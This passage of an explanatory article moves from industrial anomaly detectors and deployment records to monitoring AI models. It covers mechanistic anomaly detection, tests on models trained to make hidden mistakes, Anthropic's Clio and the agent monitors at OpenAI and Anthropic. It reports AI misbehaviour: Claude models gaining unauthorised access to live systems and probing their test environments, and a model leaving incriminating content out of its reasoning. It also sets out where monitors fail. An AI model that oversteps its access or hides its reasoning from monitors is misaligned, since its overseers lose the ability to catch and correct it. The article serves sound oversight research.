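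Even in a plant with no attacker, a fault can accidentally meet the conditions for an exclusion. For example, if a fault cuts power to a loom, the loom's load falls to zero and the idle rule may suppress the alert. The rule would be safer if it also required a planned stop in the production schedule.

### Periodic audit

An audit should sample cases suppressed by exclusions, as well as alerts and other unflagged cases. The system therefore has to keep scoring excluded cases and store the results without notifying anyone. Reviewing a few hundred unflagged cases is usually enough to reveal a very poor detector.

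A team could also give every exclusion an owner and an expiry date. If nobody renews an exclusion, the alerts it suppressed return as a reminder, and someone has to look at them. No field study has tested this.

After retuning a detector, the team should run the old and new versions on the same recorded data, as Anjum recommends. Suppose the new version catches 39 of the 50 faults known today (78%), and the old version would have caught 40 of them (80%). The retuning made the detector worse, but comparing the new score with last year's, when the old version caught 30 of 40 known faults (75%), would suggest an improvement.

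Everyday records can't replace such a test, because they leave out unreported misses. Anjum therefore treats their count of misses as a minimum. If field operators or customers increasingly report faults before the detector does, the team should run an audit immediately.

### What a deployment record should contain

Anjum's draft is an individual submission by one person at a Canadian company, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027. It is meant to fill a gap in three related documents on detecting network anomalies that an IETF working group has adopted. Those documents tell developers to reduce false alarms and misses but don't define how to measure either.

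One of the adopted documents reports 20 monitored service disruptions and 52 false positives since December 2022. If all 20 disruptions raised an alert, alert precision was 28%. The figures don't show how many disruptions the system missed, how late its alerts were, or whether another detector would have done better. A record based on the draft would include the following information:

- The share of test cases that are anomalous, and the F1-score of a detector that flags everything. If the share is b, that score is 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.57 when b is 40% and 0.10 when b is 5%.
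- The method for choosing the threshold, and how much the results change with a different one.
- The length of the time window behind each score, and the results for neighbouring lengths.
- The share of fault episodes detected, together with alert precision and the distribution of delays.
- The number of labelled cases and the dates they cover.

The draft's worked example shows why these details matter. Three autoencoders had an F1-score of 0.58, the same score that flagging everything would have achieved. Their AUCs were between 0.17 and 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In a smaller test, another detector had an AUC of 0.92 with 30-second windows, but only 0.51 with 10-second windows and 0.55 with 60-second windows.

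A team that uses operators' feedback should also record whether each label comes from an inspection or only from an operator's verdict. For each exclusion, it should record the reason, the owner and the next review date. It should also log every change to the threshold, training data and display, so that it can tell whether a drop in alerts followed a change in the plant or a change in the detector.

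The record should also name the site. The best detector in Anjum's example had an AUC of 0.96 on the main test data, but between 0.33 and 0.52 on data that another team had collected. A detector with an excellent record at one mill still needs a silent trial at the next.

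## Detectors that watch AI models

A coal mill operator can settle a doubtful alert by sending someone to inspect the mill. A reviewer checking an alert about an AI model may have the complete record of what the model read, wrote and did, and still be unable to tell whether anything is wrong.

The idea of watching AI models this way draws on practice at power stations and similar plants. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argued that powerful AI systems would need the kind of caution common in nuclear power plants and air traffic control, and that anomaly detectors should warn their operators of hazards. The detectors would have to catch most hazards with few false alarms, to prevent alarm fatigue, and operators would need candidate explanations of how each anomaly arose. Hendrycks and colleagues also hoped that detectors would catch people misusing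 AI in new ways, which are harder to recognise than familiar ones. At the time, detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag even random noise as anomalous.

### Why the full record may not be enough

Suppose a model writes 5,000 lines of code for a payment system, and a detector flags the work as unusual. A reviewer could read every line and still not know whether an odd design is a clever solution or a hidden flaw, and finding out could take longer than writing the code.

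Agents, which are models that use tools to act on their own, are also hard to monitor because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. Similarly, in the toy mill, only the combination of readings was suspicious.

The record a reviewer sees can look the same in good and bad cases. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays in place or a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, so a reviewer who has only the predicted pictures cannot tell the two cases apart.

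### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, therefore proposed examining how the model produces its output. In a set of trusted cases where the diamond really stays in the vault, its presence is the normal reason for the picture. A detector would test whether the same reason explains the prediction in a new case.

Mechanistic anomaly detection scores how unusual the model's processing is, whereas ordinary anomaly detectors score how unusual the data are. The two can disagree, because a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally. Let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output for input x, such as the predicted chance that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the aim is to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] is due to the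 normal reasons.

The post concedes that nobody yet had an adequate definition of such a reason, and that finding the reasons in a real network might prove impossible. The Alignment Research Center describes its current work as theoretical research on formal explanations of this kind. Experimenters use a simpler statistical version:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which people know that the model behaves properly.
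2. Run the model on them and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to its output.
3. Fit a description of normal activations, such as their averages and how they vary together.
4. For each new output, calculate how far the activations lie from that description, and use this distance as the anomaly score.

Nobody gives the detector examples of bad behaviour, so it is an unsupervised anomaly detector, but somebody has to vouch for the trusted inputs. A common choice for the distance D is the Mahalanobis distance:

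D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations, μ is the list of their trusted averages, and Σ is a table of how much they vary, separately and together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5, D is about 1.5. If one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, D is about 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

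A high score means the model reached its output in an unusual way, which may be harmless. In an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, Filan (2023) discusses the link between such anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem. The 2022 post suggests shutting the model down after an alert and retraining it on the flagged case, but adds that this may fail in some high-stakes situations because people may be unable to judge the case adequately even once it is flagged.

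### Tests on models trained to make mistakes

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the statistical version on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained both language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group of 16, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from a second group of 16, such as Bob. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four names from the first group. The test used hard questions with 12 different names from each group, so the detectors could not rely on matching names from the trusted inputs.

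The table shows the average AUC over the detectors, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An asterisk marks tasks on which Llama had not learned to answer differently for the Bob-like names, so the detectors had no abnormal behaviour to find.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52* |
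| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42* |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic. The real detection failures for Llama were on populations and sentiment, where the model had learned to make mistakes but the detectors did little better or worse than chance. In the population data, the correct answer unintentionally switched from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones. This flaw could have made normal answers look unusual, but Mistral's detectors still worked on the same data.

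The detectors' success on modular addition (clock arithmetic) is doubtful. Their average AUC was 0.88, but Mistral had not learned to make the intended mistakes on that task, so they must have responded to some other difference between the two kinds of prompt, perhaps the names. For a reviewer who wants to find faulty answers, each such alert would be a false alarm.

Correct alerts can also look like false alarms. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on Mistral the Mahalanobis detector flagged those cases about as well (AUC 0.83) as cases where the rule gives a wrong answer (AUC 0.79). A reviewer who checks only the answer would dismiss the alert, even though the model used the faulty rule and might get the next question wrong.

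The best detectors that used only trusted data had an average AUC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. If normal and abnormal scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 20% of the abnormal outputs. If 10 of 10,000 outputs were abnormal, reviewers would get about 2 true alerts and 100 false alarms.

Detectors that also learned from the unlabelled test outputs did better, with averages of up to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But a team must first collect a batch of new outputs, so the method suits gradual improvement better than catching the first dangerous act.

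Adding a second detector may provide little new information. The Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor across tasks and parts of the network. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two types did not improve the results.

Explaining these alerts is also difficult, because most activations have no obvious meaning. One of the tested scores might help. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and counts the active features that never appeared on trusted inputs. A reviewer could read the list of new features if someone had worked out what they mean. Johnston and colleagues tested only detection, without human reviewers, and warn that performance on real tasks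 could fall to chance.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to group conversations with its Claude models without preset categories (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Clio works without access to activations. It is unsupervised but not strictly an anomaly detector, because it does not score how unusual each conversation is.

A language model first summarises each conversation. A second program turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together, and sorts them into groups around central points. A language model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups from broad to narrow.

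Reviewers see a map or a tree of these titles. They can colour the map by features such as language, growth or the scores of safety classifiers, and select a group to see how its make-up has changed over time. In ordinary research, analysts do not see the conversations. Clio removes groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a language model removes descriptions that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether these protections suffice.

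Anthropic's safety team works without those two filters and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees have access, and they can open flagged conversations to check a suspicious group. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the employees investigated, concluded that the accounts were acting together, and removed them. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

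Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's output at several stages.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 summaries, compared with the conversations | 96% accurate |
| Titles of 183 groups | 99% accurate for random conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| 5,904 assignments to those groups | On average, 3% of a group's conversations did not clearly belong |
| 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics | 94% matched to the right topic, against 5% for guessing |

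These figures are good evidence that the titles describe the conversations, but they do not measure what share of misuse Clio finds. In long conversations on several topics, the summaries also sometimes left out some of the user's requests, a weakness that matters for reviewers.

Clio can also help people find errors in supervised safety classifiers. A language model rates each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is, and reviewers look for groups of conversations where the ratings differ from the classifiers' results. They found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

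Tamkin and colleagues treated the ratings as ground truth for this comparison after finding that they agreed well with people's ratings of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84). But a language model may overlook a harm that a classifier correctly flags, and the comparison then makes the classifier look wrong. Reviewers therefore need to read some of the disputed conversations before they change the classifier.

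Clio is unsuitable for finding a single extreme case. If one conversation in a group of 100 has the top concern rating of 5 and the rest are rated 1, the group's average is 1.04, and its title will describe the other 99. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. They treat its groups as leads to investigate.

### Who reviews alerts about agents

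OpenAI built a monitor that examines its long-running model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users know what they asked for, but they may lack the expertise to judge a security problem, and they usually want the work finished.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of past tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. But replaying known failures provides little evidence of how well a monitor catches new ones, and OpenAI has since tuned the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which could have made them miss more.

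OpenAI sends alerts to specialists when training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's activations at every step of its output. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI does not state how it trained the classifiers, so they may have learned from labelled examples, unlike the detectors Johnston and colleagues tested.

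If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass before the pause even if both steps happen on time.

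Pausing by default is a sensible rule for reviewers who cannot judge the flagged behaviour, because it does not force them to guess. But every false alarm they cannot resolve then causes an unnecessary pause. If these are common, teams will be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI has not published this system's alert precision, which would show how common false alarms are.

The automated investigators reduce the number of cases that people have to read, but people never see the cases that the investigators close, so an audit should include some of them. When the investigators refer a case to a person, a fluent summary could encourage over-reliance, as the chatbot did in the drone experiment. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable explanation of its behaviour either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include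 incriminating information in its reasoning.

Anthropic lets software do more before a person reviews the case. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, a new classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it raises an alert, the system blocks the action, ends the task and notifies a person. This limits the damage, but the reviewer then has to judge the action without seeing what it would have led to, much as a mill operator who reduces the load may never learn whether a breakdown was coming.

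These classifiers look for problems somebody has already described, whereas an unsupervised detector might find unfamiliar ones. That ability is needed because, according to Anthropic, its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Anthropic also expects monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance.

### Testing the reviewers

Johnston et al. and Tamkin et al. measured how well their tools work but not how much reviewers trust them. The statements by OpenAI and Anthropic report no study of reviewers' trust or reliance. It is therefore unknown whether reviewers dismiss true alerts about AI models, accept false ones, or can tell the two apart.

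Models trained to make mistakes would allow such a study, because researchers know which answers came from the faulty rule. They could choose questions that reviewers cannot solve in the time allowed, and measure RAIR and RSR when reviewers have the full record but cannot check the answer. Another group could also see the list of unfamiliar features, to test whether that explanation helps reviewers reject false alarms or only makes every alert more convincing.
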